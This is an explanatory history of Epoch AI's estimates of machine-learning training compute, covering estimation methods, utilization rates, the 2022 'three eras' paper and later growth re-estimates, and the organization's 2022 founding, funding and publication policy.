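Many papers don't describe the network or the data fully enough for a count. If the developers reported their hardware, the team could estimate what the chips had done:

Training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the chip's data sheet, and the utilization rate is the share of that speed the training run achieved. Sevilla told Filan that finding these numbers was a bit of detective work.

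The guide's example is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's Image GPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only that it had trained for "roughly 2500 V100-days", meaning the work of one V100 chip, made by NVIDIA, for 2,500 days. The V100's data sheet lists a peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At a utilization rate of 30%, the estimate is:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

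Besides the utilization rate, this calculation includes a guess about number format. Chips work faster with 16-bit numbers than with more precise 32-bit ones, so a data sheet lists a different peak speed for each. OpenAI hadn't said which format it used. The team assumed 16 bits, because a company training a large model has a strong incentive to save money and the engineers to do it. For work from before 2019, they assumed 32 bits. They also asked a few PhD students, most of whom said they made no effort to speed up their training.

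A wrong guess about the number format can affect an estimate of training compute more than anything else in the calculation. Epoch AI's documentation gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100 chip. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits, and these details could change the estimate fourfold.

Some papers don't name the chip. For these, the team used the average peak speed of the chips in other papers from the same year. The averages vary a lot from year to year because they are based on only 35 publications over ten years. For 32-bit numbers, the average is 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2018 and 6.8 × 10¹³ in 2019, so a model's estimated training compute would be about seven times higher if its paper came out in January 2019 instead of December 2018.

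### Utilization rates

No training run achieves its chips' peak speed, because chips have to wait for data from memory and, when many share the work, for each other. The guide lists the fractions of peak speed that various developers and researchers had measured or assumed.

| Training run | Utilization rate |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for a run that nobody tried hard to optimize | 10% |
| Cotra's assumption for a large, optimized run | 25% |
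| GPT-3 | 25% |
| OpenAI's assumption in its 2018 post | 33% |
| GShard | 39% |
| Achievable for language models on NVIDIA's A100 chips, according to Stella Biderman of EleutherAI | 40% |
| Language models by a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that tried to maximize the rate | 43% to 52% |
| LaMDA, a Google language model | 56.5% |

The team recommended assuming a utilization rate of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but said it was uncertain about both. The rate for other networks is higher because a small model may fit on a single chip, which doesn't have to wait for others. The 30% figure was already low for the best-run projects of the time, and would give about half the true compute for LaMDA. Epoch AI's documentation now puts the typical range for large training runs at 30% to 50%.

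To study utilization, the FLOP/s achieved divided by the peak FLOP/s, Hobbhahn also trained 13 standard image classifiers on a Tesla P100, an NVIDIA chip available through Google's Colab service. Measuring utilization required counting the operations in a full training step, and no tool did this reliably. Several programs counted the forward pass correctly but couldn't count the backward pass. NVIDIA's profiler covered both, but it missed some operations and, in one network, counted a single operation 16 times.

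Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates by hand but couldn't restore the missing operations. As a check, he also calculated each rate without the profiler's counts, by taking the operation count for the forward pass from one of the simpler programs and multiplying it by three. For batches of normal size, the two methods mostly agreed, and most of the rates were between 0.3 and 0.75. Hobbhahn said he had no earlier experience with such measurements. The rates also depend on two assumptions, one about number format and one about how to count a multiplication with an addition. Each affects the rates by a factor of two, and he assumed that the two effects cancel out.

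Two networks, MobileNet and EfficientNet, had rates of about 4%. Hobbhahn found these implausible and thought the profiler had miscounted a type of layer that both networks use. This explanation is doubtful, because the rates were low in every approach, including the one that didn't use the profiler's counts. Both networks are designed to do very little arithmetic per image, so the chip may have spent most of its time waiting for data from memory. If so, using the recommended rate of 40% would overstate the compute of such networks about tenfold.

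The experiments support the guide's 40% figure better than its 30% figure for language models. They used image networks on a single chip, while the 30% figure applies to runs on hundreds or thousands of chips, where the efficiency losses are different. For those runs, the team had only the rates that other people had reported.

### Accuracy and omissions

The guide recommends using both methods where possible and comparing the results. The team did this for a few models, and the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. In the February 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues therefore expected most of their figures to be accurate to within a factor of about two. When they fitted trends, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two, and repeated this a thousand times to see how much the results changed.

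The error across the whole dataset is probably larger than a factor of two. Only well-documented models allow both calculations, and those are the models for which each method needs the least guessing. The methods also aren't independent, because measuring a utilization rate requires counting operations and dividing by the number the chips could have performed. The recommended rates therefore already depend on operation counts. The close agreement shows that utilization didn't vary much among the models the team compared, but it is little evidence that the counts were right.

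Epoch AI has since adopted wider margins. Its documentation defines three grades of entry, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The range extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones, and about 31 for "speculative" ones. The speculative grade is mostly for models whose developers disclose almost nothing, and such models were less common in 2022.

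Random errors of this size would make a comparison between two similar models unreliable but hardly affect a long-term trend. A steady drift could distort the trend. If typical utilization doubled over a decade while the team kept using the same rate, their hardware-based estimates would understate the growth of compute by a small amount, about 0.03 orders of magnitude a year.

Both methods leave out failed runs and the trial versions that developers train to choose the number of layers or how fast the network should learn. The team argued that someone reproducing a model needs only the final run, and admitted that papers seldom report the others. They did count pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset, even if the developers later adapted the model to a narrower task.

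Leaving out experiments and failed runs suits a forecast like Cotra's, which concerns the compute needed for one training run, but it makes the dataset a poor guide to how much compute a laboratory uses for research. The growth rate isn't affected as long as experiments and failed runs stay in proportion to final runs, but the dataset can't be used to check whether they have. If developers now do more experiments for each finished model than they did in 2012, the compute behind a new model has grown faster than the spreadsheet suggests.

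## The February 2022 paper on three eras of training compute

By February 2022 the group had compute estimates for 123 systems, almost four times as many as the three earlier analyses combined. Sevilla and colleagues fitted trend lines to them and found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, and about every 6 months since. This is much slower than OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the slower rate, compared with 200,000-fold at OpenAI's.

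"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also proposes three eras in the history of the field. The Pre Deep Learning Era runs from 1952 to about 2010, followed by the Deep Learning Era. The Large-Scale Era begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, when a few companies started to use far more compute than anyone else. The paper's two doubling times have held up well, but the Large-Scale Era has not, and the evidence for it was already weak in 2022.

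### Choosing the systems and fitting the lines

Every system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet one of several notability criteria. Most of these, such as having more than 1,000 citations, resembled the 2021 criteria, but use in a notable setting now counted too. If two papers described the same system, Sevilla and colleagues kept the more influential one. They found candidates in literature reviews, historical accounts, older datasets and lists of the most cited conference papers. They relied on their own judgment for models from 2020 onward, which were too new to have many citations.

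They then removed systems that had used unusually little compute for their time. To find them, they gave each model a Z-score:

Z = (log C − m) / s

C is the model's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log C among models published at about the same time. A model with a Z of −2 is two standard deviations below its contemporaries. Five of the 123 systems fell below that line, often because they did something new, such as playing poker or hide and seek. (The counts vary a little between the paper's charts and tables, probably because the team kept editing the dataset while it wrote.)

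The trend lines are log-linear fits, meaning straight lines through the logarithms of the compute figures:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here t is the publication date in years and b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year.

The team estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It drew 1,000 random samples from the dataset, allowing the same model to appear more than once in a sample, then multiplied every compute estimate by the random factor of one half to two and refitted the line to each sample. The intervals below cover the middle 95% of the results.

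| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The random factor hardly affected these intervals, because errors of a factor of two are small compared with the scatter in the data. The line for all models since 2012 accounts for only 58% of the variation in log compute, which implies that a typical model was roughly a factor of ten above or below it. The intervals don't reflect any bias in the choice of systems, since all 1,000 samples came from the same list.

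The team rounded the first doubling time inconsistently, from 21.3 months in the table to 20 months in the abstract and 18 months in the conclusion. The 20-month figure is close to the 19.6 months the team got by extending the period through 2011, but 18 months matches none of its fits. The difference has little practical importance because all these figures are within the interval, as is the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

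The 2010 to 2022 row of the paper's main table probably contains a more serious error. It gives an interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months, but a more detailed table gives a much narrower one, 5.1 to 6.2 months, for regular-scale models over the same years. The row also has the trend line ending at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a level it reached around 2015, whereas by 2022 it was near 2 × 10²². The interval and the endpoint would both make sense if someone had copied them from a fit that stopped in about 2015. If so, the six-month figure was considerably more certain than the main table implies.

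### The change of speed around 2010

The acceleration is the paper's best-supported finding. Even with the wider interval, the slowest plausible doubling time after 2010 is 9 months, while the fastest plausible one before 2010 is 17 months. There was no sudden jump, though, because the earlier trend line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one starts between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is close given the scatter.

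Sevilla and colleagues dated the start of deep learning to 2010, not to AlexNet in 2012 as most histories do, because the features that made AlexNet distinctive had all appeared earlier. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics chips (GPUs) by 2006. A 2010 network for recognizing handwritten digits had up to nine hidden layers, one more than the team counted in AlexNet. Speech recognition researchers had also begun to adopt deep networks between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its competition. The choice of start date barely affects the growth rate, since training compute doubled every 5.6 months counting from 2010 and every 5.7 months counting from 2012.

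The team also fitted separate trend lines for different kinds of task. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision, every 4.8 months in language and every 6.8 months in a mixed group of smaller fields. For games the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval was so wide that compute could have been shrinking. The data included only 13 game-playing systems, ranging from modest academic projects to some of the most expensive training runs of the period.

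It is harder to say how the choice of systems might have biased the trend. The team thought its preference for large, recent models had made the doubling times too long, presumably because the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly than the rest. But the preference is at least as likely to have exaggerated recent growth, as it probably did with the parameter counts. The bias was probably small either way, because the growth rate hardly changed when the dataset later tripled in size.

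### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by eye, marking those from late 2015 onward that were well above the others on the chart. They then looked for a rule that would produce the same list, and settled on a Z-score of at least 0.76. They disclosed this order and wrote that there was room for other interpretations.

A rule made in this way can't show that the group is real. If compute were normally distributed around a single trend, about 22% of models in any period would have a Z-score above 0.76. The team classed 19 of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022 as large-scale, or 24%. The better fit of separate lines isn't evidence of a real group either, because splitting points into an upper and a lower band reduces the scatter within each band even if the bands are meaningless.

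The team also checked other thresholds. It listed 13 models that could reasonably go on either side, including OpenAI Five (which played the video game Dota 2), Switch and the image generator DALL-E. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 changed the doubling time of the large-scale models from 10.3 to 11.6 months, and that of the others from 6.0 to 6.7 months, so the growth rates are not very sensitive to the choice. But the same change increased the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32. If there had been a clear gap between two kinds of model, such a small change would have added few or none.

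The data could instead show a single trend that slowed down. To compare the two interpretations, the team split the data at December 2017, when AlphaZero appeared.

| Doubling time in months | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Large-scale, from September 2015 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

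If all the models follow a single trend, the doubling time for training compute lengthened from about four months to about five. If there are two trends, compute for regular-scale models kept growing at the same pace while a separate group of large-scale models began using more, and combining the two groups makes growth look very fast up to 2017 and slower afterward.

One of the team's two reasons for favoring two trends was that they fitted events after 2017 better. Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* showed that the largest runs fell far below OpenAI's line. This is a good argument against a single trend with a constant 3.4-month doubling time, but not against a single trend that slowed, which would also put later models below the old line.

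The team's other reason was that it thought companies had broken drastically with earlier budgets. It cited outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These figures are hard to compare because the estimators seem to have assumed very different prices. GPT-3 came less than three years after AlphaGo Zero and used more compute, but its estimated cost was about an eighth as much. The team wrote that without inside knowledge it was hard to tell whether a project belonged to a different category or continued the trend.

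It also drew some support from the regular-scale models, whose doubling time was 5.3 months before 2016 and 5.9 months after. This continuity is partly a product of the method. The team removed roughly the top quarter of models after late 2015 but kept all the large earlier ones, which lowers the later part of the trend line and would hide a general rise in compute at that point.

The slowdown also appears in the two-trend reading, but within the large-scale group, where the doubling time rises from 3.0 to 8.7 months. The 3.0-month figure is based on only seven models from a little over two years, several of them successive versions of AlphaGo.

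The figures for the shorter periods deserve little weight. For both all models and regular-scale models, compute seems to have grown faster in each half than over the whole period. This is possible only because the fitted line drops where the halves meet, in December 2017. For all models, the first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop that is implausible as a real fall in compute. With data this scattered, a line fitted to four or five years can easily come out too steep.

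### Record-setting models

A better test uses only record-setting models, those trained with more compute than any model before them. It needs no threshold, and these models matter most at the frontier. The team repeated Sevilla's earlier warning about outliers.

The records show the same slow growth before 2009, with a doubling time of 19.9 months, and then a doubling time of 7.2 months until 2016. Around September 2015, the trend line for the records jumps from about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 10²¹, some 300 times higher. After the jump, the doubling time is 7.5 months.

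That last figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of the program. With both included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in the table but a year in the text. There are also fewer records to measure, because AlphaGo Zero used so much compute that several later models count as record-setters only when it is excluded.

The records support a sudden increase in late 2015, but they give little reason to think that the largest models grew more slowly afterward. There are only seven records between 2009 and 2016 and nine after that, not counting the two AlphaGo versions, which is too few to show whether there were two trends or one trend with a step in it.

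The team said that the slower growth of large-scale models might be noise, and suggested causes in case it was real. A global chip shortage had pushed graphics cards in Germany and Austria to as much as three times their list price in 2021. The shortage can't be the main explanation, because it began in 2020 and the apparent slowdown began around the end of 2017. Very large runs also needed specialist engineers to divide the work among chips, and mistakes were expensive. OpenAI, for example, found a bug in how it had prepared GPT-3's training data and couldn't afford to train the model again. Budgets may also have been reaching their limits, and companies may have kept their largest models secret.

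### The disagreement with OpenAI

The team found almost the same doubling time as OpenAI when it restricted the new dataset to the same years. The dataset had 31 models between AlexNet and AlphaZero, compared with OpenAI's 15, and their training compute doubled every 3.7 months. OpenAI's estimate was about right for that period, but the period was unusual because it ended just as DeepMind was training its Go programs.

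Sevilla and colleagues argued that either their longer period, which ran to February 2022, or their separation of large-scale models was enough to explain the gap between a doubling time of 3.4 months and their own of 5.7. The evidence for the longer period is much stronger. With all models in a single group, extending the series to 2022 lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 5.7. Removing the large-scale models without extending the series lengthens it only to 4.5 months, and once the series is extended, removing them makes no difference.

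There may not have been much disagreement. The 95% interval around the 3.7-month figure runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so even data from 31 models from those years couldn't rule out a doubling time of six months. OpenAI's estimate used half as many models, and people who used its figure in forecasts treated it as far more exact than it was.

### Reception

Others quickly picked up the six-month doubling time, mostly without the three eras. Our World in Data used the dataset but divided the history into two periods, with compute doubling about every 21 months before deep learning took off around 2010 and about every six months afterward. Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* reproduces this summary. Our World in Data also compared AlexNet with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came 11 years later and took 100 million times as much compute to train.

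In June 2022 The Economist charted the data in *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022), a briefing on large language models. The chart, "The blessings of scale", lists the paper and Our World in Data as its sources. It covers systems from Theseus, a mechanical maze-solving mouse from 1950, to PaLM, and groups them by type, such as language and vision, rather than by era. PaLM came out two months after the paper, so the magazine was using an updated version of the dataset.

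The team's summaries give different figures for the total growth in compute. On Epoch AI's website, Sevilla and colleagues put the growth since 2010 at a factor of 10 billion. Heim, summarizing their work, puts it at a factor of 55 million over 12 years. Heim's figure fits the trend line, which rises from about 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP. The larger figure probably compares one of the biggest models of 2022 with a small one from 2010.

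Heim also pointed out that the fastest supercomputer had become only about 245 times faster over the same 12 years, so faster machines alone couldn't have produced the growth in training compute. Developers had also moved from a few chips to large clusters and kept them running for longer, which costs money, and every record-setting model since 2015 had come from industry. He thought the pace of growth was probably unsustainable.

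### Later estimates of the growth rate

Epoch AI has re-estimated the trend several times. The table converts the main results to the same units.

| Date of estimate | Models | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Notable | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| February 2022 | Large-scale | 2016 to 2022 | 2.3-fold | 10.0 months |
| 2024 | Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
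| 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| September 2025 | Notable | Since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| November 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

The most thorough re-estimate is Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from 2024. It used a dataset with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. The estimated growth rate for notable models was 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, which agrees with the earlier result. Using only models released since February 2022 gives 4.4-fold, but the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is too wide to test the trend. Epoch AI recommended summarizing recent growth as four- to fivefold a year.

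Epoch AI also abandoned the 0.76 threshold and now counts a model as being at the frontier if it was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. This is a clear improvement because adding small models to the dataset doesn't change which ten are largest. Under the old rule, adding them lowered the average and could cause an ordinary model to be classified as large-scale. The choice of ten isn't critical, since every cutoff from 5 to 20 gives growth of between 5.1- and 5.5-fold a year.

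In 2022 the team estimated that the training compute of large-scale models grew 2.3-fold a year. That slow growth disappeared when the old definition of the group was dropped. Even under the old definition, the larger dataset gives 3.7-fold a year, although this figure covers 2010 to 2024 and the two aren't strictly comparable.

Growth at the frontier still seems to have slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI compared a steady exponential with versions that allowed a break, using a statistical score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A break scored better in every bootstrap sample. The slowdown looks a good deal more like the single slowing trend that the team had argued against in 2022 than like a second trend above the first. For notable models as a whole, no version with a break was reliably better than steady growth.

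Epoch AI left the two AlphaGo versions out of the 4.2-fold estimate because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers estimated growth since 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. Over five years, the difference compounds to more than a factor of three.

Epoch AI suggested that before 2018 researchers ran experiments that were small for the hardware available, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Experiments above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. This explanation is plausible and fits Heim's comparison with supercomputers, but Epoch AI was not confident in it.

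The paper's growth rate for ordinary models predicted the frontier far better than its rate for the largest ones. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of fourfold a year, the paper's rate for ordinary models, gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁵. The ten-month doubling time of the large-scale trend gives about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly nine times too low. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months gives nearly 2 × 10²⁷, more than 30 times too high.

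This check is more favorable to the fourfold rate than a real forecast would have been. With only the data available in June 2020, Epoch AI would have estimated 3.2-fold growth a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates give between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for December 2023. Gemini Ultra's compute is also an estimate.

Only one of the paper's two dividing lines, the one around 2010, is still in general use. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI describes the three eras as one of the paper's "more speculative contributions" and directs readers to the 2024 analysis, which has no separate Large-Scale Era. Even the 2010 boundary may be a simplification. Epoch AI has suggested that growth may have accelerated smoothly over the decades, but it found no firm evidence of this in the data since 2010.

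Epoch AI later estimated that, for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips in a training run had grown 1.7-fold a year, the length of the run 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Larger clusters therefore account for about 40% of the growth in training compute. Running the chips closer to their peak speed added little.

The training compute of language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, much faster than that of other models. Most of the extra growth came from catching up with game-playing systems, which had used far more compute at the start. After language models reached the frontier around mid-2020, the compute used to train the largest ones grew about fivefold a year.

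By 2025 the models that used the most compute were no longer reliably the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant more than 50 times. Developers had found that extra training on reasoning after the main training run could give the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the main run. The largest runs still kept to the fivefold rate, and Epoch AI expected leading models to return to it once developers learned to scale up the additional training.

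In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* again showed the training compute of notable models growing 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The newest figure, in *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, covers only frontier language models. Their training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, or about 10,000-fold in total.

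## The founding of Epoch in April to June 2022

When the three-eras paper came out in February 2022, its six authors listed six different institutions and had no organization of their own. By the end of June they had the name Epoch, a grant of nearly $2 million and open jobs to fill.

### From side project to organization

Open Philanthropy supported the work before Epoch was founded. In June 2021 Sevilla still depended on his doctoral grant from the European Commission. By February 2022 Open Philanthropy was funding him, as he and his colleagues acknowledged in the paper. Open Philanthropy gave $42,000 to AI Safety Support, a charity for people working on AI safety, to scale up Sevilla's research group. The grant is undated but probably comes from the same period, since the group had no name yet and needed a charity to receive the money. It may be the funding acknowledged in the paper.

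The best-known account of the founding, Henshall's TIME profile, puts the pause in Sevilla's doctorate too early, before the calls for volunteers. The first version put the pause after the February paper, but TIME corrected the article the day after publication to put it before the paper. If the correction and Sevilla's CV are both right, Sevilla stopped work on his doctorate in the first weeks of 2022, when the dataset was nearly finished.

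Henshall writes that Sevilla sought money from donors after the paper had gone viral in parts of the internet. This is true of the large grant that came in June, but Sevilla already had some funding from Open Philanthropy when the paper appeared. Henshall also writes that the group had documented every significant AI model ever created, which overstates its coverage of 123 systems.

In April 2022 the group held its first retreat, where the members decided to form an organization. They chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll and announced the organization on June 27, in a post on their new website and on the Effective Altruism Forum.

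This sequence explains why some sources date the start to 2021 and others to 2022. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the history on its website, says the group started as volunteers in 2021 and founded the organization after the success of the 2022 paper. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* gives April 2022 as the founding date. 2021 fits as the start of the dataset and April 2022 as the start of the organization, although Epoch was not public and did not have its main grant until June.

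### Founders and advisers

Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing Epoch*, named seven founders. The roles below are the ones that Epoch AI listed later.

| Founder | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Director | Mathematics and computer engineering; doctoral research on Bayesian networks |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director | Economics of computing at MIT; earlier led strategy at Metaculus, a forecasting website |
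| Lennart Heim | Strategy specialist | Research on compute and policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Pablo Villalobos | Staff researcher | Mathematics and computer science; former software engineer |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Research fellow | Machine learning at the University of Tübingen |
| Anson Ho | Staff researcher | Physics degree from the University of St Andrews |
| Eduardo Infante-Roldán | Software engineer | Software development |

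The first six wrote the February paper. Infante-Roldán looked after the website and helped with other programming. His full biography on an early version of the site was "Eduardo does some programming." Three volunteers who had helped compile the dataset, Cerón, Burtell and Nanjajjar, were not among the founders.

Not everyone worked at Epoch full-time. When Villalobos and colleagues published their paper on the parameter gap in July, only Villalobos and Ho listed Epoch as their sole affiliation. Besiroglu, Heim and Hobbhahn also listed the institutions they had given in February, and Sevilla still listed Aberdeen. Heim's main job remained at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sevilla was also interim director of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which he had co-founded in 2021 to improve the management of global risks in Spanish-speaking countries.

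Epoch's two advisers were Tom Davidson and Neil Thompson. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, where he had written a report that forecasts when advanced AI will be developed based on how long similar research goals have taken, without estimating how much compute the AI would need. Thompson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied trends in computing. In 2020 he and his coauthors had argued that deep learning's need for compute was growing faster than hardware was improving, and that progress through such increases in compute was becoming infeasible.

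The announcement originally named MIT as a close collaborator. The founders removed the name and explained in a footnote that they could work with individual researchers there but had no permission to imply a partnership with the institution.

They kept Open Philanthropy on the list of close collaborators, and it had considerable influence on the new organization. It was the main funder and Davidson's employer. Ho had just written guides to two Open Philanthropy forecasting models, Cotra's and Davidson's. Open Philanthropy also supported Thompson's research from March 2022, according to *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)* (2023), a grant notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money.

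Few other funders cared about forecasting transformative AI in 2022, so some overlap was hard to avoid, but it meant that Epoch's funder was also one of the main users of its research and had a say in what it studied. The dataset also had readers well outside this circle, at Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD.

### The fiscal sponsor and the first grant

A group of researchers in several countries can't easily receive a large grant or employ people without a legal entity, accounts and contracts. Epoch avoided most of the work of setting these up by using a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants and handles administration for projects that have no legal status of their own. AI Safety Support had probably done something similar for the smaller grant.

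The sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a think tank in the effective altruism movement that had grown from 1.5 full-time positions to nearly 50 in four years. Rethink Priorities (2022) presented its program for such projects that September. For a fee, it offered budgeting, accounting, contracts, recruitment, help with new staff and a website. The founders of a sponsored project kept decision-making authority, while Rethink Priorities supervised the project's operations and finances.

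This distinguished Epoch from the projects that Rethink Priorities ran itself and controlled until they ended or became independent. The two organizations still collaborated on research, because Rethink Priorities had its own AI governance and strategy team. Peter Wildeford wrote under Epoch's announcement that his organization, Rethink Priorities, was excited to be "both an accelerant and a partner".

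The sponsor may have helped most with recruitment. In *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Greig and Fargo quote Sevilla crediting the sponsor's staff with freeing hundreds of hours of work and making Epoch's recent hiring rounds possible. The quotation comes from an appeal for new clients, so it is not neutral, but the claim is believable because nearly all of Epoch's founders were researchers.

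Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022, almost 47 times the earlier $42,000. The very brief published reasoning describes Epoch's research on trends and forecasts, and places the grant within Open Philanthropy's focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. There is no public assessment of the dataset, the team or what the forecasts would be useful for.

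"General support" means that Epoch could spend the money as it saw fit instead of on one agreed project. Volunteers had done the work in their spare time a year earlier, and Epoch used the money to build a staff. The announcement listed two to four full-time jobs in research and management, with salaries from $60,000 for entry-level roles to $80,000 for senior ones.

### The mission and the research agenda

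Epoch's stated aim was to clarify "when and how" transformative AI would be developed. The founders considered these the core questions for policymakers, technical researchers, and grantmakers deciding what to fund.

Knowing "when" is useful because a grantmaker who expects transformative AI in 10 years will fund different work from one who expects it in 50. For "how", the founders referred readers to an argument by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that takeoff speed matters a great deal to alignment research. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from modest effects to overwhelming ones, and alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If takeoff is slow, researchers can test their methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, but if it is fast, they may have to get the methods right beforehand.

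The research agenda had two parts. In the first, Epoch would collect data on the previous two decades of machine learning, explain the trends and extrapolate them. In the second, it would use economics and statistics to build quantitative models of when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would develop. Epoch also left room for other topics in AI governance where the team had something to add, such as policy on access to compute.

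Sevilla and colleagues expected to use measured trends as inputs to the models, and to use the models to decide which trends to measure. For example, Cotra's report made a rough assumption about the price of compute, which could be replaced with a measurement from a dataset of past chips and their prices. A forecaster could also change one input of her model at a time and see how far the date moved. The superforecasters' answers for spending, prices and algorithms moved Cotra's median by about 40 years, so these inputs were worth measuring.

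This is a sensible way to choose projects, but a forecasting model can only show the importance of quantities it already contains. A team that takes its priorities from Cotra's model will collect more data on compute and may learn little about whether compute is the right thing to study.

Sevilla told Henshall in 2024 that Epoch wanted to do for AI what William Nordhaus had done for climate change. Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize, built models that link economic growth to emissions and warming. The comparison fits Epoch's plan well, since Nordhaus also combined measured trends with economic modeling. But it makes AI forecasting sound more mature than it was in 2022. Well-tested physics links emissions to warming, and nothing comparable linked a given number of FLOP to an effect on society.

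The founders also wanted other people to do this kind of work. They wrote that good progress required a whole field of AI forecasting, and they committed to developing tools and gathering data for it. They had already released an interactive chart and the dataset behind the February paper. The first forecasting publications were Ho's two guides to existing models, which made those models easier for newcomers to criticize.

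### Could publishing speed up AI?

Two days after the announcement, a reader with the username ofer asked how Epoch decided what to analyze and how to communicate it. Good analysis of transformative AI could be very valuable, ofer wrote, but getting many people excited about building larger models could do harm. The reader's example was The Economist's chart of Epoch's data, titled "The blessings of scale". The reader said the process for making such decisions mattered a lot, but wasn't claiming that the article had done harm.

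The question was awkward for an organization whose main grant came from a program to reduce the risks of advanced AI. If a chart of rising compute led investors or governments to pay for larger training runs, Epoch would be adding to the risks its funder wanted to reduce.

Sevilla replied with Epoch's publication policy. Before a paper or post came out, the team announced it internally, and any staff member could object. The staff discussed the objection and held the work back if they concluded the harm outweighed the benefits. If they couldn't agree, they asked trusted partners for advice. They shared some of the unpublished work privately, case by case.

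Another reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often this had happened. Sevilla remembered three long discussions about particular publications, none of which had led to a substantive change. He could also think of at least three cases in which the team had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for example to avoid drawing attention to a topic. So the team had mostly exercised caution earlier, when choosing and drafting its work, and the formal policy had not yet stopped anything. Stein-Perlman said that editing seemed more likely than suppression, and Sevilla agreed.

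Sevilla had at first downvoted the follow-up question, explaining that asking organizations about projects they have kept secret is bad practice because they might have to lie. He then decided that he was overthinking it and withdrew the downvotes. But the exchange exposed a limitation of the policy of withholding dangerous findings. Outsiders can't judge how well a group applies it, because they can't see what the group withheld.

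He also defended openness more generally. He wished people in AI thought more often about how publications can cause harm, but believed the AI safety community had become too reluctant to discuss such matters in public. Companies already had huge incentives to invest in AI, so he thought talk about scaling was unlikely to make them invest much more. People worried about safety, however, would benefit from the best guesses of those who studied scaling closely.

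The argument about companies is fairly convincing. The leading laboratories can't have learned much from Epoch about how fast compute was growing, because the dataset consisted largely of numbers from the developers' own papers and OpenAI had published a much steeper curve in 2018. The argument is a weaker answer to ofer's actual concern about many people becoming excited. Readers of The Economist include investors and officials who had never seen OpenAI's chart, and Sevilla didn't address them. One chart in a long article probably had little effect on them, but neither side offered any evidence.

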